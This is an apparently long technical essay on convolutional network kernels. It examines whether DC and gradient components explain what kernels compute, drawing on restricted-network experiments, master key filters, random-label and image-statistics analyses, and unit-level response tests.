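| 6 | 71.6% | 53.5% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 65.7% |
| 9 (all) | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Random guessing would score 1%. The low-order components do better in every row, and by a wide margin in most. Three of them do slightly better than the eight that remain when only DC is removed. This is stronger evidence for the low-order components than the ImageNet result because it compares them with other sets of components. ResNet20, a small network for which the thesis includes no reverse test, behaves similarly in the forward direction, scoring 43.0% with DC alone, 62.8% with three components and 68.1% with all nine.

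The restricted networks were trained with the settings that worked best for the full network, so they might have done somewhat better with settings tuned for them.

With the DC and gradient components removed, VGG16 still assigns 53.5% of images to the correct one of 100 classes, about 73% of its baseline accuracy (right-hand column). It does this even though none of its kernels responds to a uniform patch or an evenly sloping one.

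This makes it hard to say that the low-order components "account for" a given percentage of accuracy, as the paper and the thesis both do. Three components reach 91% of baseline and the other six reach 73%. These figures add up to 164%, so they can't be shares of a total. The two groups' contributions evidently overlap largely, and how much a component adds depends on which others are present. Adding D02 and D20 raises accuracy by 3.4 points when combined with the four lowest-order components, but by 17.8 points when combined with the three highest-order components.

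Restricted networks can partly make up for missing components by combining layers. Two left-right gradients in succession respond to a stripe, as the alignment between layers already suggested. Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its later output, can also subtract a blurred copy of the input from the original. If a flat 3×3 kernel does the blurring, the combined effect is a kernel with 8/9 at the centre and −1/9 everywhere else, which has no DC or gradient component and responds to spots.

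With DC components alone, ResNet20 reaches 63% of its baseline accuracy and VGG16 only 44%, possibly because ResNet20 has skip connections and VGG16 doesn't. Each kernel in the DC-only ResNet20 only averages its inputs, even if the network as a whole has learned to detect spots. A restricted network can therefore reach high accuracy even if a kernel-by-kernel description misses what it computes.

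### Eight kernels in place of thousands

Work on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a newer kind of network, makes the difference between truncation and retraining easier to see. The network is depthwise-separable, meaning that each channel first passes through its own 7×7 spatial kernel, and 1×1 layers then mix the channels. It has 6,624 of these spatial kernels.

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) proposed that depthwise kernels tend towards the same general shapes whatever the dataset, architecture or depth. This challenged the common view that filters become more specialised in deeper layers. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the proposal to eight shapes.

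To find the eight, Babaiee and colleagues subtracted the mean from each trained kernel in a collection of public models and scaled it to length 1. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent each kernel by one number between 0 and 1. Fifty evenly spaced numbers gave them fifty candidate shapes. They then replaced every kernel in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest match of the form

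new kernel = a × candidate + b

where a and b are chosen separately for each kernel. Next they removed candidates one at a time, always dropping the one whose loss hurt accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight were left. A second search among close variants of the ten best candidates produced the final set, the "master key filters".

Lindeberg and colleagues replaced these eight learned shapes with idealised ones built from Gaussian smoothing and simple differences between neighbouring pixels. Four are slopes centred about half a pixel to one side, two are centred slopes, one is a small blob, and one sharpens the image by subtracting a Laplacian of a blob. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny under two procedures. In the first, the researchers swap the kernels in a trained network and change nothing else. In the second, they freeze the kernels and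 train the rest of the network.

| Spatial kernels | Exchanged, no retraining | Frozen, rest of network trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned kernels | 83.0% (no exchange) | 82.79% (not frozen) |
| Eight master key filters | 76.7% | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised filters | 65.70% | 82.54% |
| Eight random filters | 0.10% | not in either comparison |

The 76.7% is impressive because the network's other weights had never adapted to the new kernels. It is about 92% of baseline, a level that truncated VGG16 and ResNet50 reached only after retraining. The choice of shapes matters, since ten evenly spaced candidates left the same network at 1.0%. Babaiee and colleagues selected the eight by their effect on this network's accuracy, which could inflate the result, but the same eight also work in networks that were not used to select them. ConvNeXt V2 Huge falls only from 86.3% to 82.8% when the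 eight shapes replace its 49,632 kernels. HorNet Small, which has a different architecture, falls from 83.5% to 78.1%.

Replacing the learned shapes with idealised ones lowers accuracy by another 11 points if the rest of the network stays fixed (first column). This drop shows that the trained network depended on details that the idealised shapes leave out. When the rest of the network trains with the kernels frozen, the difference in accuracy between learned and idealised shapes shrinks to 0.15 points (second column). Taken alone, this smaller difference would wrongly suggest that the idealised shapes are an almost perfect substitute for the learned ones.

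The frozen networks also relied on earlier training. Lindeberg and colleagues chose which of the eight shapes each channel would get by matching against a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, and they initialized the other weights from a pre-trained model before training for 300 epochs. The arrangement of shapes across the network therefore came from ordinary learning, even though the kernels never changed. Assigning the shapes at random would show how much this arrangement contributes to accuracy.

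### Closer fits and final accuracy

Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of fitting the idealised shapes, and the results give reason for caution about using energy as a measure of function. Two of the methods minimise the squared difference from the learned shapes, one using a single width for each shape and the other allowing different horizontal and vertical widths. The second can always match the first, so its squared error can't be larger. Yet the exchanged network scores 62.3% with the more flexible fit and 63.8% with the simpler one. The best result, 65.7%, comes from a method that instead matches how widely the weights spread out from the centre.

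An energy share also measures squared difference. The six fits show that a fit with a smaller squared error does not necessarily preserve more of what a network does, at least when the differences between fits are modest.

In another run, the researchers let the widths of the idealised shapes change during training. The average width of the blob, by far the most common shape, rose from about 0.6 to 0.8 pixels, and widths varied a great deal between channels. Accuracy rose from 82.54% to 82.61%, a difference about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Blobs of quite different widths therefore worked almost equally well, so final accuracy is weak evidence of which width an ordinary network would have learned.

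The success of the eight filters supports describing kernels as small blobs and local slopes, for which Gaussian derivatives are a better basis than the DCT. It doesn't directly support the three DCT components, although the vocabulary sounds similar. The idealised shapes are small, and the low-order patterns of a 7×7 grid describe small shapes poorly. A Gaussian blob 0.6 pixels wide has about 7% of its energy in the three low-order components, close to the 6% expected of a random 7×7 kernel, and the sharpening filter has less than 1%. Together these two shapes stand in for 77% of the kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Even the centred slopes, the most gradient-like of the eight, have only about 20% of their energy in the gradient components of the 7×7 DCT.

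### Can biases replace the DC component?

Lindeberg and colleagues say that biases can compensate for a kernel's base level, but a bias can do so only where the local mean is constant. For example, adding 0.1 to every weight of a 7×7 kernel raises the output by 9.8 where the channel's local mean is 2 and by 24.5 where it is 5.

The exchange experiments don't test the claim, because each new kernel has exactly the same DC component as the one it replaces. The components match because the best value of b, as Babaiee and colleagues show, is the mean of the trained kernel. This is also true of the eight random filters, which keep every kernel's DC component and add only a poorly matched shape. With these filters, accuracy falls to 0.10%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The DC components alone are therefore of almost no use in a trained ConvNeXt.

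The frozen networks are more relevant. In the form that Lindeberg and colleagues describe, all eight master key filters sum to zero, whereas the idealised blob and sharpening filter each sum to one. If the frozen runs used them in that form, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny had no DC component in its spatial kernels and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy. That would fit the idea that DC is dispensable, but it would not show that the biases compensate for its absence, because each ConvNeXt block also has a skip connection that carries the local mean past the spatial kernel.

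VGG16 has biases but no skip connections. Removing only the DC component lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.0% to 65.7%, even though the network could adjust its biases throughout training. Biases evidently can't fully replace the DC component in that network. For ConvNeXt, a direct test would repeat the kernel exchange with b set to zero and then retrain only the biases. Until someone does this, an analyst has no good reason to leave DC coefficients out of a description.

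### Frozen random filters

Accuracy under a restriction doesn't prove that the permitted patterns explain what a network detects, because networks with random spatial kernels can still be fairly accurate. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) trained common networks with their spatial kernels frozen at random starting values, while everything else, including the 1×1 layers, learned as usual. On ImageNet, most of the networks lost between 3.2 and 8.2 percentage points of accuracy compared with normal training, though ResNet-18 lost 35.

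The results differ because ResNet50 and the other networks with small losses have a 1×1 layer after each spatial layer, and ResNet-18 doesn't. This layer in effect builds new kernels from weighted sums of the old ones, as with the three fixed filters described earlier. Given enough random kernels, it can build any kernel.

Having enough random filters is a demanding condition in practice. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, so a layer needs 576 random filters before their weighted sums can produce every possible filter. The first 3×3 layers of ResNet50 have only 64 filters. They also have normalisation and a ReLU before the 1×1 layer, which the argument leaves out. The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee the small accuracy losses found in such networks.

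Gavrikov and Keuper tested the idealised case by placing a 1×1 layer directly after each spatial layer of ResNet-20 and increasing the number of random filters. With 128 times the usual number, the network with frozen filters reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, and the ordinary network reached 91.6%. They attribute the slight advantage to regularisation, meaning that building kernels indirectly makes the network less likely to fit accidents of the training data. With that many filters, freezing them no longer restricts which kernels the network can build. In a layer with 16 input and 16 output channels, nine times the usual number is enough to give 144 random filters, as many as there are weights in a 3×3 filter over 16 channels.

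Kernel size also matters. Gavrikov and Keuper found that learning the spatial kernels improves accuracy only slightly at 3×3 and more as kernels grow, because large random kernels are a poor starting point. When a restricted 3×3 network loses little accuracy, part of the reason may be that learning the spatial kernels adds little at that size.

### Why three components are a real restriction

Accuracy with DC and gradient kernels says more about which kernels a network needs than accuracy with frozen random filters does. A 1×1 layer can combine random filters into whatever kernel it needs, but any mix of the three DC and gradient components is another kernel of the same type, so most kernels are ruled out. VGG16 reaches 66.6% on CIFAR-100 under this restriction, which shows that low-order kernels are sufficient for most of the accuracy. The results with frozen random filters don't show the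 same for random patterns.

The reply shows that DC and gradient components are sufficient for the task. But the restricted VGG16 is a different network and may tell the classes apart differently, using several layers to do what one higher-order kernel does in the ordinary VGG16.

Sufficiency does not make the three components unique. In *DCFNet* (2018), Qiu and colleagues applied the same kind of restriction, making each kernel a learned mixture of a few fixed patterns. Accuracy held up particularly well with smooth patterns called Fourier-Bessel bases, but it also held up with random ones. Mixing can't undo this restriction, so some small sets of random patterns are sufficient too.

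Even so, some patterns work better than others. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2023) fixed all the spatial kernels in advance and trained only the mixing layers. A pool of sixteen edge filters outperformed random kernels. Because the mixing layers were trained in both cases, the advantage must come from the kernels' shapes. That fits the large gap between low-order and high-order components in the reverse test.

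The reverse test compares the three low-order components only with the three highest-order ones, which are probably among the worst possible choices. A fairer test would be to train VGG16 on CIFAR-100 with several sets of three random orthogonal patterns. On average, such a set captures a third of the energy of every DCT pattern, including DC and the gradients, so its accuracy would probably fall between 30.6% and 66.6%. The closer it came to 66.6%, the less the choice of DC and gradients in particular would explain why the low-order components reach 91% of baseline accuracy.

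## Whether image statistics alone produce the pattern

Networks may learn mostly DC and gradient components because photographs are smooth, rather than because recognising objects requires them. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so most of the variation in a small patch is low-order. Standard training changes each weight in small steps that reduce the network's error, and the size of a step depends on the inputs that reach the weight. Training could therefore copy the smoothness of photographs into the kernels whatever the labels are. If so, we could infer little from low-order kernels about what the task requires.

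### Comparing first layers by their energy profile

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested this account on first layers. Two networks rarely learn the same filters in the same order, so Chowers and Weiss compared how much energy each layer as a whole puts into a common set of patterns. They obtained the patterns by applying PCA to image patches, not to kernels. A 3×3 colour patch holds 27 numbers, which gives 27 patterns u₁ to u₂₇, ordered by how strongly they occur in the images. For a layer with K filters w₁ to w_K, the energy profile is

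eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

The formula projects every filter onto pattern i, squares the results and averages them. Two layers are similar if their profiles are highly correlated. The table gives the correlations for VGG11, a smaller version of VGG16, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
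| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The network in the second row was trained with a random class assigned to every image. Since nothing in an image predicts its label, the network can only memorise the labels. Its first layer still ends up with nearly the same profile as that of a network that learned real categories.

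The labels make some difference. On CIFAR-10, two networks trained on true labels correlate at 0.99, while a network trained on true labels and one on random labels correlate at 0.90. That gap is almost as large as the effect of switching from VGG11 to ResNet18.

The profile also leaves out how the patterns combine within each filter. Suppose one layer has a flat filter and a left-right gradient filter of equal energy, and another has two filters that each mix the same amounts of DC and gradient, one brighter on the left and one brighter on the right. The two layers have identical profiles, but only the first has a filter that responds to a vertical edge and ignores uniform brightness. The random-label result therefore shows that the layers contain similar amounts of each pattern, but not that they contain the same detectors.

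### A frozen first layer

The profile does not seem to be important for recognising objects, at least in deeper networks. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting values. For the deeper networks, accuracy and loss were almost the same as with a trained first layer, evidently because later layers compensate.

Later layers can easily compensate for a random first layer. A 3×3 colour filter has 27 weights, and the first layer of a standard VGG has 64 filters. Ignoring the ReLU, weighted sums of 64 random filters can reproduce any 3×3 colour filter, so a random first layer discards very little. Filters in deeper layers have many more weights, so the same argument would require far more random filters there. The experiment shows that the network doesn't need the first layer's learned profile to be accurate, but this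 result can't be extended to the deeper layers, which hold nearly all the kernels.

### The formula for a linear network

To explain why the profiles agree, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters, no ReLU, and an output that averages the responses over all positions. Leaving out a small remainder from the starting weights, and combining the constants, its energy profile after t training steps is

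eᵢ = c × [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ

Here λᵢ² is the average energy of pattern i in the training patches, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and c is the same for every pattern.

The expression in square brackets is the fraction of pattern i that the network has learned so far. Each step multiplies the remaining error for that pattern by 1 − ηλᵢ². This factor is small for patterns that are strong in the images, so the network learns them in far fewer steps than weak ones.

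The division by λᵢ comes from two effects. Even if the labels are unrelated to a pattern, a finite training set contains small accidental correlations between them, proportional to λᵢ. Fitting a given correlation requires a weight inversely proportional to λᵢ², so their product is proportional to 1/λᵢ. This result does not depend on the labels, which is why true and random labels can produce the same profile.

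After a few steps, the formula is roughly proportional to λᵢ, so the patterns that are strongest in the images are also strongest in the filters. After very many steps, it approaches 1/λᵢ, and the weakest patterns in the images become the strongest in the filters. This second state is called whitening because it gives every pattern equal strength in the layer's output and removes the correlation between neighbouring positions. In between, the profile peaks at patterns whose energy λᵢ² is about 1.26/(ηt), and this peak moves towards finer patterns as training continues.

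Real networks follow the formula closely. With t chosen for the best fit, its correlation with trained profiles averaged 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with 0.1 for random starting weights. Real first layers also partially whiten the images. The correlation between positions 10 pixels apart is above 0.5 in the original images. Random filters leave it almost unchanged, while trained filters reduce it to about 0.2.

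The derivation assumes that labels are uncorrelated with individual patterns and that patches from the same image are uncorrelated with each other. For the first assumption, Chowers and Weiss measured correlations close to zero on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of ImageNet. The figure of 0.5 at 10 pixels contradicts the second, so the good fit on real networks is stronger evidence than the proof. Every filter in the simple network also receives exactly the same updates, so the theory can't explain why a real layer develops different filters for different angles and colours.

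### Flat, sloping and wavy components from smooth data

The leading patterns uᵢ resemble the DCT patterns. PCA produces these shapes from almost any smooth data, so they do not show that photographs are built from edges.

Take a row of three pixels with equal variance. Let neighbours correlate at 0.9 and the two outer pixels at 0.81. Nothing else about the data matters to PCA, which gives

| Component | Share of variance |
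|---|---|
| (1, 1.03, 1) | 91% |
| (1, 0, −1) | 6% |
| (1, −1.93, 1) | 2% |

These are almost exactly the three DCT vectors, even though the data could be blurred random noise with no edges. The middle one, (1, 0, −1), is a principal component whenever the correlation between pixels depends only on the distance between them, and smoothness determines only its rank.

The same thing happens on larger grids. Park (2024) shows in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* that if a system has the same statistics at every position on a lattice, its principal components correspond to waves, and the variance of each component corresponds to the strength of its wave.

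Small shifts in position have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which all neurons have the same bell-shaped response z(t), but researchers record each with a slightly different delay τ. For small delays,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ z′(t)

so the components resemble the bell and its slope, even though no neuron has a slope-shaped response. Kernels can produce the same artefact. Suppose half the kernels in a layer have rows of 2, 1, 0 and the other half have rows of 0, 1, 2. After subtracting the average, PCA finds a single component, which is a pure left-right gradient. Yet every kernel in the layer is 60% DC and responds strongly to a blank patch.

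Other fields have the same problem. Genetic similarity between populations tends to fall with distance, and this alone creates periodic shapes on maps of principal components, which can be mistaken for traces of particular migrations. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, built models that remove this effect. In neuroscience, Shinn showed that smooth or shifted signals yield oscillating components even when the underlying process doesn't oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, argue more generally that very different datasets can have similar principal components, so it is hard to attribute a component to a particular cause.

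### Principal components of learned kernels

Frija-Altarac and Toews show the DCT patterns next to the principal components of natural images and those of VGG16's kernels, which Fukuzaki and Ikehara published in 2022. All three sets start with a flat pattern and two gradients, a resemblance that Shukla and Toews also mention when they introduce their operators. Smoothness would be enough to produce it in all three cases, so if we already know that trained kernels are smooth, we learn little more from the shapes of their components.

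The kernels' smoothness is not an artefact of PCA. The rise in low-order energy during training is measured with DCT patterns, which are fixed in advance, so PCA can't have created it. It is still unclear whether the task or the images cause this rise.

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper collected kernels from models trained for 11 kinds of task on 71 datasets, which they sorted into 16 visual categories, including medical scans, seismic data and astronomy. The components look similar in most groups. This is some evidence for a common statistical cause, since most of these images are smooth whatever they depict.

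One exception is models trained on computer-generated fractals, which seem to need the components in a different order, and perhaps different components, as we would expect if kernels reflect the statistics of the training images. Another is discriminators, networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones, whose kernels look almost untrained. This counts against a purely statistical account, because smooth images evidently don't guarantee smooth kernels, and the way training proceeds must matter too.

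Gavrikov and Keuper also followed a small network, ResNet-9, as it trained on CIFAR-10. The spread of its kernels stayed about the same along the main components but shrank along the minor ones. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, could cause this shrinkage, because patterns that are rare in the inputs produce weak updates that would do little to counteract the pull. If so, kernels would become low-order mainly by losing their initial noise.

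### "Intermediate frequencies" and low-order dominance

Chowers and Weiss find that first layers are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and insensitive to very low ones. This finding appears to contradict the claim that the DC component and the lowest-frequency gradients dominate.

Part of the explanation is that "intermediate" means something different on a small grid. Extend the three-pixel example to a greyscale 3×3 patch, with the same correlations across and down, and put the energies of the nine patterns into the formula. The filters then divide their energy as follows:

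| Component | Very early | ηt = 1 | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 83% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| Two gradients | 12% | 55% | 1% |
| Six higher-order | 5% | 33% | 99% |

In the middle column, the profile peaks at the gradients, which are weaker in the images than the DC component but stronger than the higher-order components. The low-order share is 67%, between the published averages for ResNet50 and VGG16, although training used no labels. This shows only that image statistics could produce such a share, because a different training time would give any share from 95% to 1%.

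The two measurements also cover different parts of the network. The averages of 79% and 62% come from 3×3 kernels across the whole network. VGG16's first layer has very few of these kernels, and ResNet50's has none. The first layer could easily ignore uniform brightness even if deeper layers have a large DC share.

An energy profile also treats a filter's red, green and blue kernels as one pattern, while Frija-Altarac and Toews decompose each kernel separately. The blue-yellow filter described earlier is 100% DC by their measure, but the energy profile counts it as a colour pattern. This pattern is weaker in photographs than uniform brightness, so it comes later in the order. Some of the "intermediate" sensitivity may therefore be sensitivity to flat patches of colour.

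It is unknown whether the statistical account holds in deeper layers, and Chowers and Weiss leave the question open. It plausibly does, because neighbouring positions in a deep layer depend on overlapping parts of the photograph, so their values should be similar. Values after ReLU are also never negative, so every active patch has a DC component.

### What averaging over a layer can hide

The symmetry score of Alsallakh and colleagues shows how badly an average can represent the kernels behind it. It compares a layer's average kernel K, scaled to length 1, with its seven rotated and mirrored versions T(K):

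S = 1 − (1/14) Σ ‖T(K) − K‖

A perfectly symmetric kernel scores 1, and a pure left-right gradient scores 0.31. Average kernels in the inner layers of image classifiers tend to be highly symmetric, while individual kernels are often directional.

If every kernel in a layer is 10% DC and 90% gradient, with half the gradients pointing left and half right, the average kernel is flat and has a score of 1. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the layer blurs its input, even though it mostly detects changes.

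Image statistics may contribute to this cancellation. Alsallakh and colleagues found that symmetry improves when training includes randomly mirrored images, which make left and right equally common. They also found that symmetry worsens when a network is made much smaller, so the images can't be the only cause.

Energy shares and energy profiles avoid cancellation because they square each coefficient before averaging.

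### Four controls

An analyst who finds low-order structure in a trained network can use four comparisons to test where it comes from, listed here from the easiest and most basic to those that need more interpretation.

| Control | If the structure remains | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The architecture, starting weights or measure produces it | Training produces it |
| Random labels | Images and the training method are enough | It depends on the real labels |
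| Images with altered statistics | The altered property isn't the cause | The altered property is needed |
| Three other patterns | DC and gradients aren't special | They describe the kernels unusually well |

Comparison with an untrained network rules out the simplest errors. Low-order energy passes this test in the published averages, but the high proportion of antisymmetric kernels under the averaging definition doesn't.

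When random labels are compared with ordinary ones, both networks should train for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, since the formula predicts that the profile changes with ηt. Stopping them at the same accuracy would confuse the effect of the labels with the effect of longer training. Chowers and Weiss also checked that their measure can detect a task's influence. They sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten equal classes by their energy in the fifteenth pattern, and the correlation between profiles from these labels and profiles from random labels fell to around zero. The high correlations with ordinary labels therefore don't come from an insensitive measure. Deeper layers still need this control, because Frija-Altarac and Toews compare the energy shares in those layers only with those of untrained networks.

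Whitening is the most direct way to alter the images. It gives every pattern the same energy, so the formula predicts a flat profile and a low-order share of one third. If training on whitened images still produced a share well above a third, smoothness in the images couldn't be the cause. A fall to a third would support the statistical account, though less clearly, because whitening also amplifies fine noise, which could make the task harder. Chowers and Weiss made a smaller change by strengthening one pattern in every patch and leaving the labels alone. The profile changed as the formula predicted.

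Rotating photographs by 90 degrees leaves them just as smooth, so the total gradient share should barely change. Any preference for horizontal or vertical gradients should rotate with the images, as weight banding does.

Principal components of image patches won't work as a comparison for DC and the gradients, because on a 3×3 grid the two sets of patterns nearly coincide. Sets of three random orthogonal patterns are better, and they capture a third of the kernels' energy on average. PCA on the kernels, without subtracting their average, gives the largest share that any three patterns can capture. The share captured by DC and the gradients is informative only relative to these two figures.

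### Detecting edges without a task-related cause

Even if image statistics explain all the low-order structure, the filters can still detect edges. A Prewitt kernel responds the same way to a vertical edge whether an engineer chose its weights or a network learned them, either from real categories or while memorising random labels.

Such filters may also be useful. According to a long-standing theory in neuroscience, early vision should remove the predictable part of its input, since neighbouring points carry much the same information. Chowers and Weiss note that applying this principle to natural images yields Gabor filters like those in the first layers of trained networks. A filter could therefore get its shape from image statistics and still help with many tasks.

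If image statistics alone produce the pattern, a kernel's shape is not good evidence of what the task requires. If random labels produce the same gradients, the gradients in a cat-and-dog classifier are no evidence that it tells the animals apart by their edges. To support that claim, an analyst would have to find structure that appears only with the real labels, or change the unit's response to edges and see whether the classifier's answers change.

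## Testing whether components predict a unit's responses

Frija-Altarac and Toews measured the energy of each component, the accuracy of restricted networks and the orientation of trained kernels. None of these measurements compares a single trained unit's response to an image with the response predicted from the components.

### Why weight energy can mislead

A kernel's response varies from patch to patch because the patches' own coefficients vary. If those coefficients are uncorrelated with each other, their contributions to the variance add up:

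response variance = Σ kᵢ² × vᵢ

Here kᵢ² is the kernel's energy in pattern i, and vᵢ is the variance of that pattern's coefficient across the patches. A large weight on a pattern that barely varies in the images has little effect.

Suppose a kernel has a total energy of 1, most of it in the higher-order components. The input variances below are invented, but as in photographs, they are larger for coarse patterns than for fine ones.

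| Component | Kernel energy | Input variance | Product | Share of response variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 92.6% |
| Gradients | 0.1 | 4 each | 0.4 | 3.7% |
| Higher-order | 0.8 | 0.5 each | 0.4 | 3.7% |

An analyst looking at energy shares would call this a higher-order kernel. On these images, its output mostly follows local brightness.

The model of image statistics in the previous section gives similar results. At the intermediate training time, the DC component has 12% of the first layer's energy and the higher-order components have 33%. Multiplying by the input variances gives their shares of the response variance, which are 72% and 4%. In the limit of very long training, where Chowers and Weiss predict whitening, all nine patterns contribute equally to the response variance even though almost all the energy is higher-order.

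A component that drives most of a unit's response may still have little effect on the rest of the network. If two units both respond to brightness, a later unit could subtract one's output from the other's, which would cancel most of the DC contribution. In the example, the gradients and the higher-order components would each make up half of the remainder.

The formula also leaves out correlations between patterns. In the 3×3 patches with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, the coefficients for DC and D20 correlate at about −0.1. If all the higher-order energy in the example were in D20, even a correlation this small would add or subtract 0.4, as much as D20 contributes on its own.

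Correlations matter far more between colour channels. The blue-yellow filter has DC coefficients of 1, 1 and −2. If each input channel's DC coefficient has a variance of 100, applying the formula channel by channel gives a response variance of 600. But if every pair of channels correlates at 0.95, the true variance is 30, because the filter cancels the variation the channels share. Splitting the coefficients into brightness and colour before applying the formula avoids this error.

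Deeper layers have hundreds of correlated channels, so measuring is safer than using the formula. An analyst can run photographs through the network, calculate the low-order part of a unit's summed input at each position, and compare it with the full sum.

### A test with edges, gratings and colours

For a first-layer unit, the test goes as follows.

1. Write down the predictions before showing the unit any images. The gradient means give the preferred edge direction θ and its strength G. The DC remainder gives the preferred hue, which is atan2(√3(g − b), 2r − g − b), with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°.
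2. Show the unit edges at many angles and positions, gratings with several stripe spacings, and uniform patches from around the hue circle.
3. Record the summed input before ReLU as well as the output, since ReLU hides everything that inhibits the unit.
4. Find the edge direction and hue with the largest response, and report how far each is from the prediction.
5. Predict the unit's output on held-out photographs from its low-order components and bias, and report the share of response variance explained.
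6. List the results for each unit, together with G and the size of the colour remainder.

For the blue-yellow filter, the hue formula gives 60°, which is yellow. If G or the remainder is close to zero, the filter has no real prediction to test, so the analyst should leave it out of the average error.

Angular error is judged against the error from random guessing. An edge can face any direction in a full circle, so a random guess is wrong by 90° on average. If the test includes every phase of a grating (every position of its stripes), the grating looks the same after half a turn, so a random guess is wrong by only 45° on average. Judging grating errors against the 90° baseline would make them look twice as good.

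The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative if the prediction is worse than always guessing the average. In the example kernel, the low-order components explain 96% of the variance before ReLU, but DC alone explains 93%. An analyst should also report the DC-only figure and the result for three random orthogonal patterns, as in the earlier controls.

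A gradient description can have a fairly high R² and still give a large angular error. Suppose a kernel has 20% of its energy in a left-right gradient and 80% in D02, the pattern with a middle row of one sign between two rows of the other. With the input variances from the table, the gradient explains 67% of the response variance. It predicts a preference for vertical edges, but for a sharp edge between brightness 0 and 1, the largest response is 0.55 if the edge is vertical and 0.63 if it is horizontal, so the predicted angle is wrong by 90°. R² is fairly high because photographs contain mostly gentle slopes, where the gradient dominates. The angle is wrong because a sharp edge also contains the patterns that the description leaves out.

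### Baselines and hue sweeps

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, provide a tested procedure for much of this testing. They trained 2,490 small networks and measured how their units responded to greyscale gratings at a range of angles, stripe spacings and phases, and then to every whole-number hue from 0° to 359°. They call a unit opponent if it responds more strongly to some stimuli than to a black image, and less strongly to others.

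Their results show why a unit's responses need to be measured. For each of four units in the second layer of one network, they first mapped how each input pixel affected the output, which is the nearest equivalent to a first-layer filter. Three units appeared to be greyscale edge detectors, but their tuning curves showed that all three were also opponent for hue. The fourth appeared to have a coloured centre and a contrasting surround, but no grating lowered its response below the baseline.

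For a test of DC and gradient components, a uniform grey of the same average brightness as the stimuli would be a better baseline than black. A black baseline hides edge preferences in units with a strong positive DC component. For example, the kernel with rows of 0, 1, 2 is 40% gradient, but it has no negative weights, so no image with non-negative pixel values can lower its response below its response to black.

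The hue sweep has the same weakness as the hue rotation by Kihara and colleagues, since its yellow has twice the average brightness of its blue. It also follows straight lines between six fully saturated colours, so a linear filter's response always peaks at one of those six. This explains why Harris and colleagues found that untrained units prefer the same six hues. A correct prediction of 40° would differ from the measured peak by at least 20°, because the nearest of the six hues is 60°. A circle of colours around mid-grey, with a constant average of the three channels, avoids both problems.

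Edge angle and hue may also be the wrong properties to vary, especially beyond the first layer. Plain edges and uniform colours would not reveal what the fifteen units in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* respond to. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes earlier work on a middle layer of InceptionV1 in which activity changed with the number of fruit or people in an image, or with how blurred the foliage was. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* used 362 shape stimuli from experiments on neurons in the brain. If a unit's tuning to edges is weak, a wider set of stimuli like this can show whether it responds more strongly to something else.

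### The evidence for curve detectors

The most thorough model for such a test is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which set out to show that ten units in InceptionV1 detect curves, each at a different orientation. The paper distinguishes several claims that people often conflate. The curve itself must cause the response, rather than something that tends to occur with curves. Each unit must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and must not have an unrelated second function. The family as a whole must cover all orientations.

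The unit examined in most detail, 3b:379, has a positive output in only 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The images covered the unit's whole range of activations. Those that activated it strongly were reliably curves, but those that activated it weakly were much more mixed.

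Since strong responses are rare, counting the images that activate a unit gives a poor impression of what it does. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for 90 images and 30 for another three. The three images make up 3% of its activations but half of its total output. Measured by share of total output, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the response of 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images, and they found unlabelled, subtle curves in many images. This explanation is plausible, but one of the researchers did the labelling, and it covers a single unit.

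Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial curves, varying their orientation and radius. The best ones raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The unit tolerated a wide range of radii and responded more strongly as an angle became a smooth curve. But barely visible changes in a drawing could alter the response by several standard deviations. They saw the same problem as early as InceptionV1's second layer. Measuring a tuning curve at a few widely spaced angles could easily miss this sensitivity, so the test needs small steps and several versions of each stimulus.

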